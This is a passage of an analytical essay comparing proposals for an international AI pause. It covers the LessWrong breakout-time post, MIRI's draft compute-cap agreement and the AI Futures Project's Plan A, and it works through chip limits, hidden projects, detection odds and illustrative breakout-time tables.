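Breakout time depends on how capable the permitted models are and on how many chips a violator has. In the proposal's example, a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and N chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits only a weaker model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, and 2N chips. A government that wants to keep a stronger model could therefore accept fewer chips, much as Iran could have kept more uranium in exchange for fewer centrifuges.

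The post contains no formula, but a simple one shows what the example implies:

breakout time = remaining computation ÷ chips + time that extra chips do not shorten

If the last term were zero, the author's example would mean that a violator starting from Fable 5.0 has twice as much computation left as one starting from GPT-6. Some work, such as designing experiments or waiting for results, doesn't get faster with more chips. The table uses invented numbers in which the weaker model leaves twice as much of both kinds of work, including 6 million chip-months of computation compared with 3 million for the stronger model.

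| Permitted model | Chips | Computation | Other work | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 100,000 | 30 months | 6 months | 36 months |
| Weaker | 200,000 | 30 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Weaker | 250,000 | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months |

In this example, the parties could allow 2.5 times as many chips with the weaker model and keep the same breakout time. This multiple depends on how much of the work chips can speed up, which the proposal does not estimate.

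Even without an exact rate, negotiators can use breakout time as a common unit, as they did for Iran's centrifuges and uranium. If one side wants to delete a model and the other wants to remove chips, they can compare how many months each step would add to breakout time.

The proposal limits the number of chips each entity can hold, but a government that wanted to break the agreement could take over the chips of ten companies that each hold 100,000. In the first row of the table, the computation would then take three months and the whole breakout nine months. The Iran deal avoided this problem by limiting the country's total capacity. An AI agreement between states would have to do the same, or calculate breakout time from the chips a government could seize.

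### Deleting existing models

The author believes that at current rates AI is only one to two years from full self-improvement, so a pause at today's frontier would start with a breakout time shorter than the target. The author's "gut instinct" is to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author thinks GPT-6 could not improve its successors without humans but would greatly speed up the work of building an AI that could, so permitting it would leave less room for error.

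Deletion can set developers back only to the level of the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Adding that lag to the author's estimate of one to two years gives 18 to 32 months at the present pace. The lower part of that range is below the two-year minimum, so the agreement would still need tight limits on chips. Deletion may also add less than six to eight months, since engineers who have built a model once can probably rebuild it faster. Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges similarly made it harder to restore the country's one-year breakout time.

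A second benefit of deleting the frontier models is that companies could no longer train cheaper models on their outputs, a method called distillation. The author says that Chinese companies in particular have relied on it.

Barnett and Scher had reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They wrote that AI systems able to automate AI research might make breakout times very short even with little compute, so countries might have to delete them and return to weaker ones. Verifying the deletion, they added, "appears difficult". Showing inspectors that a file was erased doesn't show that no copies remain. Deletion would therefore work well against thieves and countries that never had the model, but it wouldn't slow a party that secretly kept the weights. That party's breakout time would have to be counted from the deleted model.

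### A limit that moves

Under the proposal, the limits would tighten when circumstances change. A pause would probably ban research into more efficient algorithms, but over time someone would do some of it illegally and publish the results. In the proposal's example, the agreement permits Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and the best open-weight models are at the level of Model 5. If someone leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient, the authority that oversees the pause should strongly consider ordering the destruction of Model 8 and lowering the limit to Model 7. If someone instead releases an open-weight model above the permitted level, it cannot be recalled, so the authority should reduce the number of chips each entity may hold.

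The author calls this a toy example and notes that efficiency and capability are not the same thing. Once the limit has fallen to Model 5, deleting more models no longer helps because everyone can download that one, so only chip limits remain.

The rule could also give a rival a reason to cause a leak. If a leak leads to the deletion of Model 8, its owner loses its best model, while a rival at the level of Model 7 loses nothing. The parties could reduce this problem by tightening chip limits for everyone instead of deleting the model, although whoever has the most chips would lose the most.

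States may resist such an authority in any case. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a cap on training compute could be relaxed over time. He argues that states will want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that an agreement is more likely to be violated if it preserves too little sovereignty. He assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply. Under those conditions, a country ordered to delete its best model because of a leak elsewhere could refuse.

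### Uranium and AI compared

The author thinks the central difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that progress in AI speeds up further progress, because AI chips and models are tools for building better AI. Every pound of enriched uranium takes the same amount of work, and having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up production of the other half. A finished bomb doesn't help build more bombs either.

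The point about bombs is correct, but the work of enrichment is less evenly spread than the author suggests. Most of it comes early, so a state with a partly enriched stock has little left to do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculates that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% took about 55,330 SWU to produce and would need only 564 more to reach 90%. The 5,060 centrifuges that the deal allowed would have needed about 12 years for the first step and 45 days for the second.

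This unevenness supports the proposal. The negotiators capped enrichment at 3.67%, far below the dangerous level, to preserve time, and the author wants to limit AI in the same way.

Enrichment and AI research still differ in how the speed of the work changes. A stock of partly enriched uranium reduces the remaining work but doesn't change how many SWU a centrifuge does in a year. A better AI model reduces the remaining work and may also make the researchers faster. Suppose the remaining work would take 36 months at today's speed, but research speeds up in proportion to the share of that work completed, until it is k times as fast at the end as at the start. The work would then take 36 × ln(k) / (k − 1) months.

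| Speed of research at the end, compared with the start | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| the same | 36 months |
| 2 times | 25 months |
| 3 times | 20 months |
| 7 times | 12 months |
| 10 times | 9 months |

An analyst who ignored the speed-up would be wrong by a factor of three if research became about seven times as fast. The proposal's three-year target allows for an error of that size, but not for the larger error from a tenfold speed-up or for additional mistakes about the amount of work or the number of chips.

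Iran had no bomb when it signed the deal, while the world already has a large stock of AI chips that nobody monitors well. New chips would be easier to control than centrifuges, however. For most centrifuge parts the author counts at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, but ASML has no competitor, and only the German company Zeiss makes the optics for its machines. Control over these companies would lengthen any route that requires new chips, but it would not slow a violator who uses existing ones.

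### Pauses that limit only chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen other researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, with no breakout target. Two of them explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones, possibly with an approved model's weights built in. Older chips would gradually go out of use.

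In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group argue that a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model significantly beyond the current frontier, and would have to persuade the world that those chips were doing something else. The plan keeps existing models in use and lengthens breakout time only by reducing the number of training chips, so breakout time would be shortest at the start, while the old chips were still running. That is a serious weakness if the LessWrong author is right about GPT-6. The Mint estimate also concerns large training runs, but a violator might reach a dangerous capability through better methods or a little further training.

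Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable* also expresses the limit in chips, arguing that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous model requires a site large enough to detect, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This threshold can be combined with a breakout time. In the first row of the invented table of model levels and chips, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need 300 months, or 25 years. If better algorithms cut the computation tenfold, it would need 30 months, the same time a declared site with 100,000 chips needed before the improvement. The breakout time at hidden sites could therefore be long when a pause starts and become short even if nobody builds a larger hidden site.

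The LessWrong post makes no such calculation. It doesn't estimate the remaining computation, the speed-up from AI or the number of chips a violator could use, so its target cannot yet be turned into a limit on particular models and chips. Some inputs are available. Finke, for example, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and bases his recommended notice period for leaving an agreement on that figure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), published two months after the post, calculates a related quantity, the time a follower needs to catch up with a paused leader, and finds that it falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over a two-year pause.

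## A cap on training compute: the draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Unlike the LessWrong post, an earlier proposal sets exact limits but no target for breakout time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), perhaps for decades. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

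The endpoint is ASI, which the draft defines as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The draft gives no estimate of the breakout time to that point, but its limits are precise enough to calculate how long a violator's chips would need.

### The limits

The draft limits the computation in a training run and the number of chips that anyone may keep outside monitored sites.

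| Level | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP in a training run | Larger runs need advance notice and approval from inspectors |
| 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Nobody may exceed this |
| 10^24 FLOP in a training run | Nobody may exceed this |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities |

The 10^24 cap is slightly below the computation used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24). The drafters would prefer to cap capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model.

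The limit on further training applies to models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many will be public. An agreement can't stop people from running those models, but it can forbid large modifications to them.

Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and consent in writing.

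Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, which they would then update at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. In a talk three months before the draft came out, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) had put the threshold at eight.

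Inspectors would monitor these facilities continuously. Besides installing cameras and measuring power use, they could apply the methods that Scher and Thiergart described in 2024, such as rerunning some of the declared work and limiting the data that passes between groups of chips. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

### What the authors say about speed and detection

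The authors calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the 10^24 cap, and they would register the largest clusters first.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

In most rows, inspectors would register the cluster at about the time it could first pass the cap, or slightly before. But this is true only for the smallest cluster in each size class. A cluster of 9,000 chips would also have until day 10, although it could pass the cap in about 31 hours. The two years allowed for the smallest clusters also conflict with the 120-day deadline in the draft's text. If the authors are right that models at the cap are not yet dangerous, a few days' delay in finding a large cluster would do little harm.

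The paper doesn't estimate how long it would take to detect sites that a government hides on purpose, only how hard the search would be. It describes finding 100,000 chips as easy and finding 10,000 as probably also relatively easy. It says the difficulty is unclear for 1,000 chips and that finding fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. Larger sites are easier to find partly because they use more power. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. In his talk, Scher worried that both the US and Chinese governments might hold back some chips before registration and set up secret projects with a few of their top scientists.

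### From hidden chips to days

Because the cap is well below the endpoint, the time to reach it is not a breakout time. The calculation can be extended to larger runs with a simple formula, which is not in the authors' paper:

days = C ÷ (N × 10^15 × 0.3 × 86,400)

C is the number of FLOP the run requires and N is the number of H100-equivalents. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP a second, and the formula assumes that training achieves 30% of that speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day.

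| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.6 years | 66 years | 660 years |
| 1,000 | 39 days | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 39 days | 386 days |
| 100,000 | 9 hours | 4 days | 39 days |

Nobody knows the right value of C. According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. None of them was a superintelligence, so 10^26 is a reasonable example, though the right value could be much higher.

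Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest number that the institute expects intelligence services to be able to find. Its training run passes the legal cap after four days and reaches 10^26 FLOP after 386. If the other parties need 120 days to respond, they have to discover the site within the first 266 days.

The result is sensitive to the assumed chip speed. The authors assume that chips use a less precise number format, which doubles their speed, and run at 50% of the maximum. Each chip is then 3.3 times as fast as in the formula, so 16 chips reach the cap in two years instead of 6.6. At that speed, the 10,000 hidden chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 117 days. With a response time of 120 days, the margin would be negative even if the other parties learned of the site on the first day.

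The formula covers a single successful run. It leaves out the time to build the site, collect data, do the research and engineering, and repeat runs that fail. If experiments and failed runs took as much computation as the final run, the 10,000 chips would need 772 days. But a state could build the site and prepare the data before the agreement took effect, and those steps would then add nothing to its breakout time. Scher thinks a government that expected registration in a year might do this.

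A violator could also start from a published model instead of training a new one. The paper defends the 16-chip line partly on the ground that so few chips would need two years to reach the 10^24 cap. But the limit on further training is ten times lower, and 16 unregistered chips would exceed it in about eight months by the formula, or in 73 days on the paper's assumptions. The formula can't show whether that much further training could make an existing model dangerous.

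### What each provision adds

The cap determines how much of the work a party can do legally. A run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP uses 1% of the computation of a 10^26 FLOP run, so a violator aiming for 10^26 would have to do almost all of the work illegally. Iran's enrichment limit allowed more of the work, since enriching uranium to 3.67% takes 59% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The cap offers less protection against a violator that starts from a model trained before the agreement.

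Registration reduces the number of chips a violator can hide, and in the formula a tenfold reduction makes the run take ten times as long. If a state has 100,000 chips and inspectors account for all but 10,000, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 386 days instead of 39.

Monitoring chip factories keeps the hidden stock of chips from growing. Scher tentatively estimates that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could track everything that leaves them. However, China is developing its own supply chain. The draft would also let the coalition limit yearly chip production, because a party that had accumulated many chips could break out faster after withdrawing. A state that wants to leave would also have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

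Inspections at declared data centres mainly shorten detection time. A government that openly took over 100,000 declared chips could finish a 10^26 run in 39 days, but the inspectors would know at once, so other countries would have nearly all that time to respond. The institute wants chips concentrated in few places partly because other countries could then disable them more easily. It also mentions stronger measures left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's clusters. If such a switch worked, 39 days would be ample time to respond.

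The coalition would look for hidden sites using national intelligence services, whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum, and challenge inspections. Once the coalition's Executive Council ordered a challenge inspection, the state would have 24 hours to grant access, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal. But the Council would decide by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that could order an inspection by majority vote. That version would make it harder for a suspected state to delay detection, but the United States and China may be less willing to sign it.

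Even if an inspection is vetoed, any party with credible evidence of work towards ASI may take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks and seizing chips to military strikes as a last resort. Except in emergencies, it should try measures such as sanctions first. The Council reviews the action, and the other parties agree not to retaliate if it was measured. The draft gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. These deadlines could shorten the response by weeks, but they would not help much if governments then hesitated to use force against a nuclear power, which is the most important case for this agreement.

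### Why the authors restrict research

If an agreement limited only computation, AI could still improve through better methods. The authors estimate from past trends that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, and the size of cluster that inspectors must find would shrink at the same rate. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the authors doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

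The institute worries more about a sudden advance, which might come with little warning. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips, and the cap and the register would then offer little protection.

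The draft would therefore restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, let developers spread training over unmonitored sites, or lead to better AI chips. A division of the coalition's technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

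To verify these restrictions, governments would mostly have to keep track of people. The institute counts about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and believes that those critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized runs they approve, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. The coalition could also test the resulting models and lower the thresholds if a given amount of computation had started to produce more capable AI. In his talk, Scher called verification of the research ban "one of our big question marks".

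### Objections and replies

The authors concede that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, end the US lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Scher compared the roughly $10 billion market for the ozone-depleting chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets the size of a market against the value of a company, but he still thought the AI industry was much larger. The authors reply that people could keep using existing models, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the agreement. A government that considered the risk negligible, or thought that companies could make ASI safe in time, would have no reason to accept this argument.

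Another concern is that inspectors would end up policing ordinary computing. On the formula's assumptions, 16 chips would need 660 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a 16-chip limit seems much stricter than necessary. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends low thresholds on the grounds that nobody knows how much computation is dangerous and that algorithms will improve before an agreement takes effect. It adds that very few individuals own 16 H100s. Owners of small clusters could keep their chips but move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

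That would still affect universities, and military and intelligence data centres, for which the authors propose less intrusive checks. They accept that governments could misuse the monitoring to control people, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of ASI.

A third objection is that hidden chips are too hard to find. A violator could spread its training over many small sites, and 625 clusters of 16 chips would add up to 10,000 chips. The draft forbids this, since it counts chips that work together as one cluster, but each site would be in the size range MIRI considers hardest to detect. MIRI's later paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that large secret projects need many people and chips, which a determined intelligence service would probably notice, but acknowledges that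 a small group working on a new approach might escape attention.

Critics could also say that the draft is too lenient because it lets AI chips continue to exist. The institute agrees that breakout time might therefore be short. If countries instead dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The institute chose to keep the chips because people benefit from using existing AI, and because it believes that inspectors could track the chips and that governments would act on what inspectors found. The draft therefore allows a shorter breakout time and depends on faster detection and response, which require good inspections.

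The institute also acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and it suggests starting with smaller steps such as exchanging information and giving advance notice of large training runs. But delay would weaken the plan. In August 2025 the institute judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to advance ASI substantially just by being run, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If existing models could do much of the research themselves, inspectors would also have to check what every large group of chips was being used for, which the institute considers much harder. If the LessWrong author is right about GPT-6, a cap on new training runs would leave a violator with a powerful research tool that it could run on permitted chips.

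## A hidden project under the AI 2040 pause plan

MIRI's draft would stop AI near its 2025 level. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a later stop. The United States and China let AI improve under supervision until it matches top human experts, and only then pause it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, recommends this plan, called Plan A, but does not predict it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted, and the plan delays it until 2040. The group has since revised its material, and the figures below are those its members and readers quoted around the release.

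Under the plan, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and open their research to outsiders. The group believes that about 99% of AI compute sits in data centres large enough to declare, and that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. The danger is that a government runs a project on undeclared chips. The group's estimates for such a project imply a breakout time. *Agreements Have a Clock* tests whether such a deal would still leave each side time to respond as compute grows.

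### How many chips a hidden project could have

A supplement to the scenario estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China runs the effort well and starts it a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. A reader quoted the estimate under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026), a follow-up post on open research questions.

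The group expects the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, which turns the percentages into chips.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Hidden project in the story | about 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate, before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |

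In one branch of the scenario, China attempts a hidden project with only a third of the median number of chips. In the discussion under the follow-up post, a member of the group pointed out that the 1.5 million figure is "before accounting for detection". The interval already leaves out diversions that produce unambiguous evidence, so this probably refers to the risk that the other side finds the project once it is running. Larger projects are easier to find, so those that survive would tend to be smaller than the median. That may explain some of the difference, but an agreement also has to hold against a project of 1.5 million chips or more.

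Even the smaller figure, 500,000 chips, is large compared with those in the other proposals. That many chips would fill fifty sites of the smallest size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable.

The estimate also depends on American competence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that in the scenario the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart the United States. A government that kept worse track of exported chips would face a larger hidden project. The estimate covers only a hidden Chinese project. China would want the same calculation for an American one, and the United States might be able to divert more chips because its companies own more.

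### How slowly it would advance

By the chips-to-days formula in the section on MIRI's draft, 500,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. The group still expects a project of that size to advance slowly, because developers also need compute for many experiments to learn what to train next. About half of the world's 200 million chips would be used for AI research and development, and the hidden project would have 1/200 as many.

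The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes the final, self-accelerating phase of AI development six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The relation is less than proportional, which helps the violator. This can be turned into a breakout time if each further tenfold cut slows the work by the same factor again, which is an extension of the group's estimate:

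breakout time = T × (C ÷ N)^a

T is the time a project at full speed would need, C is the number of chips it would use, and N is the number of hidden chips. The exponent a is the base-10 logarithm of the slowdown, which is 0.78 for a sixfold slowdown. The table uses 18 months for T, since superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario without a deal. It uses 20 million for C, which assumes that five equal projects share the chips used for research.

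| Hidden chips | 3.5 times slower per tenfold cut | 6 times slower | 8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 18 years | 54 years | 96 years |
| 500,000 | 11 years | 26 years | 42 years |
| 1.5 million | 6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 2.8 million | 4.4 years | 7 years | 9 years |

The project in the story would arrive well after 2040 on the central estimate and at roughly 2040 on the most favourable one. A project of the median size would arrive in about 2040 on the central estimate. With 2.8 million chips and the mildest slowdown, it would arrive in 2033, before the planned pause begins. So if the hidden project is as large as the group's own median, its slowness doesn't protect the agreement for the whole period, and the agreement depends heavily on detection.

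The AI Futures Project attributes most of the uncertainty about the slowdown to not knowing how fast software is improving now. It considers an estimate of this rate central to judging any policy that works by limiting compute. Team members also had different intuitions about hidden projects while writing, and they still report "substantial uncertainty".

Breakout time also depends on when the deal starts. In the scenario, the two governments act about a year before AI can automate coding. One member of the group said hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal came after AI could automate coding, and less worrying if it came well before. A later start reduces T in the formula. If a project at full speed were only six months from superintelligence when the deal began, every figure in the table would fall to a third of its value, and the median project would need less than four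 years.

### How the odds of detection build up

In a passage that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, the group gives the hidden project less than a 10% chance of success in this scenario, because it would have to "stay undetected and make fast enough progress". The group concludes that such a project wouldn't be worth attempting.

The 10% is the chance that a project both escapes detection and moves fast enough to succeed. The group thinks that the other side would very probably find a project of 500,000 chips even with present methods. By 2040 it expects to be very confident that no such project exists, because it expects reliable lie detectors and audits that can check how someone is using an AI system without exposing its secrets. It suggests that researchers try to speed up both technologies, provided that they develop lie detectors in the open so that no single actor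 or government can control them.

A constant yearly chance of detection gives a rough picture of how the odds accumulate.

| Chance of detection each year | Still hidden after 3 years | After 6 years | After 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 57% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 31% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% | 9% |
| 30% | 34% | 12% | 2% |

A slow project therefore gives inspectors more chances to find it. If the project needed 11 years, a 19% chance of detection each year would be enough to push its odds of staying hidden below 10%. If it needed six years, the yearly chance would have to be 32%. The other side also needs time to respond, so if that takes a year, only detections in the first five years of a six-year project would help.

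The table probably overstates the inspectors' chance of finding a hidden project, because it treats each year's chance as independent. A project that has escaped notice for three years may have done so because its operators are good at hiding it, and the chance of finding it in the fourth year would then be lower. Better technology would raise the yearly chance, but it arrives late. A large project with the mildest slowdown would finish in 2033, possibly before the lie detectors that the group counts on are ready.

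The reader who quoted the 10% figure objected that China might gain from cheating even if its hidden project never succeeded. Slowing American AI could be a goal in itself, so signing the deal and running a hidden project would be "a win for China no matter the outcome". But China would also get that benefit by signing and complying. The hidden project would add only a small chance of success, and its discovery could end the deal and return the American companies to full speed. The objection does show that a government might sign without sharing the plan's aims, and such a government would lose little by cheating if the other side responded weakly.

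The 10% also refers to winning the race to advanced AI, and a hidden project could be useful without winning it. The AI Futures Project has not settled whether the two countries should agree to ban AI superweapons. A country that violated a ban might gain a military advantage by building them in secret, but an arms race might follow if there were no ban. Superweapons might require less AI progress than superintelligence, and the breakout time would then be shorter.

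### Why the plan adds chips and restrains algorithms

AI improves through more compute and through better algorithms, and a pause plan can allow either. Plan A deliberately lets the legal stock of chips grow while heavily limiting algorithmic progress. A member of the AI Futures Project explained in the same discussion that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to hidden projects. When a legal laboratory finds a more efficient way to train a model, people carry the idea out in papers, conversations and job changes, but a hidden project gains nothing when the laboratory installs more chips.

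If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds a year, which is MIRI's figure for algorithmic progress, each hidden chip does the work of three after one year, nine after two and 27 after three. In the formula, the 500,000 hidden chips would match the full-speed project's 20 million after about three years and four months. Without limits on algorithms, a breakout time measured in decades would soon fall to a few years, even if the hidden project never obtained another chip.

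Growth in legal compute reduces the danger that a rival will gain a lead, because it makes the hidden project's share of the world's compute smaller and its advantage less important. In a discussion of the plan, one participant noted that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might give it a great deal if the world had dismantled its chip industry. The other main danger, loss of control, depends on the hidden project's own speed, which growth in legal compute does not reduce.

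The plan's open research rule seems to work against its limits on algorithms, because a hidden project can read everything the legal ones publish. The case for openness is that outsiders need to understand what AI companies are doing. The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* argues that scientists outside a company often can't specify in advance which information will matter for judging its risks. If all the research were public, they could discuss it with anyone from the first day.

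In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, a critic called instead for restricting AI research through security clearances for researchers, criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, and an exchange of officials between American and Chinese laboratories. He cited the transformer, which Google published freely and on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success. A member of the project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, though he was open to them if the political will existed. Another participant objected that if each country had officials in the other's laboratories, both governments would learn about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could then run it secretly. Secrecy would reduce the number of possible violators, but the two most capable ones would remain.

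The AI Futures Project would prefer to make leaked ideas less useful to a hidden project, so it asks how governments could encourage algorithms that work well on very large clusters and poorly on small ones. Only the legal projects could use such algorithms. A reader of its announcement claimed, without a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress already depends on scale. If so, a hidden project with few chips would gain little from published research and would struggle to make its own discoveries. Otherwise, the plan's limits on algorithms have to be much stricter.

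Another reader considered what could happen if a hidden project found a far better algorithm by itself. He assumed that running a human brain takes one petaFLOP per second (10^15 operations per second), about the speed of one H100. At that rate, 1.5 million chips could run more than a million brain-sized minds, and he imagined the project training one of them at a hundred times human speed. The group's member replied that this was a reason to restrain algorithms rather than chips. The reader then asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the algorithms everyone else had agreed to avoid. Inspectors can't stop it at a site they haven't found. The plan relies on the project having too few chips for the necessary experiments, so the answer again depends on how much the discovery of algorithms requires large experiments.

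Model weights and outputs can leak, as can ideas. A thief who copied the weights of the best legal model would skip most of the research that the table of breakout times assumes. In the scenario, scaling therefore stops at first and resumes in January 2030, once the participants are confident in their defences against theft. The group says the date could slip without harming the plan, but that the plan depends to some degree on the two sides eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent theft. The group is also looking for better ways to limit what a violator could gain by training on a legal model's answers.

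### Secret breakout and open breakout

The researcher Tom Davidson objects that Plan A piles up "dry tinder", according to the AI Futures Project's summary of his critique. The plan lets countries build a great deal of compute and relies on rules to keep it away from the research that leads to superintelligence. If the rules broke down, a government could quickly redirect all of it to that research. The growth in chips makes a hidden project unimportant, but it would also make an open violation faster.

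The formula shows the size of the conflict for a government that controls half of the world's chips, assuming the central slowdown. The first calculation uses the 2029 chip level, and the second uses a hypothetical tenfold increase.

| Violation | Chips | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden project in the story | 500,000 | 26 years |
| Hidden project of median size | 1.5 million | 11 years |
| Open, with half of the 2029 stock | 100 million | 5 months |
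| Open, after tenfold growth | 1 billion | 26 days |

The two open figures are probably too short, since more chips don't speed up every step, and the slowdown estimate concerns cuts in compute rather than increases. But they also leave out a factor that would shorten the time. By 2035 the legal models would match top human experts, so a violator would have less distance left to cover than in 2029. Suppressed algorithms would also make the release more sudden. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that a simple breakthrough would have a much larger effect in a world full of chips than in one that had slowed chip production and let algorithms advance.

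An open violation is visible at once, so detection uses up none of the breakout time. If the other side needed three months to respond, it would have two months to spare with a breakout time of five months, but would be about two months late with a breakout time of 26 days. With a hidden project, by contrast, the response could be slow as long as detection came in time.

Plan A makes the growth reversible. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the chips the other had built since the deal began, either with kill switches under its control or by attacking data centres in third countries. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its in Canada, so that each could reach the other's and an attack would be less likely to start a world war. A government that broke the deal would lose the advantage it was trying to use.

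If this worked, it would lengthen the breakout time from 26 days back to about five months, but no further, because the 100 million chips from before the deal would remain in place. Both governments would also have to accept that a rival could destroy very expensive infrastructure, and trust the rival not to do so over a false alarm. A government preparing to break the deal would first look for ways to disable the switches, so inspectors would have to check them constantly.

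The AI Futures Project also sees Davidson's point as a reason to study a version of the plan that would limit capabilities mainly by limiting compute. It concedes that this version would be easier to enforce than its own. A contributor to the scenario, who had been calling this variant "Plan A*", wrote in the thread on the project's announcement that in many possible futures, heavy restrictions on chip supply would gain 15 to 30 years on their own. A reply in the thread counted the variant among about five plans that compete with Plan A.

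With fewer chips in the world, less compute would be available for an open breakout. Algorithms would continue to advance, though more slowly because researchers would have less compute for experiments, and a hidden project could use any advances that leaked. The variant would therefore make an open breakout take longer but a secret one take less time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much algorithmic progress slows when large experiments stop, which the group lists among its unanswered questions. The group says governments may have to cap compute anyway if limits on algorithms don't work.

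The choice also depends on how likely the deal is to collapse. The group wants someone to study how often past agreements have broken down and how far those cases resemble a deal of this size. The legal stock of chips should stay small if the deal is likely to fail within a few years, while a hidden project that runs for a decade is a greater danger to a stable deal.

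## A model in which the time to respond shrinks during a pause

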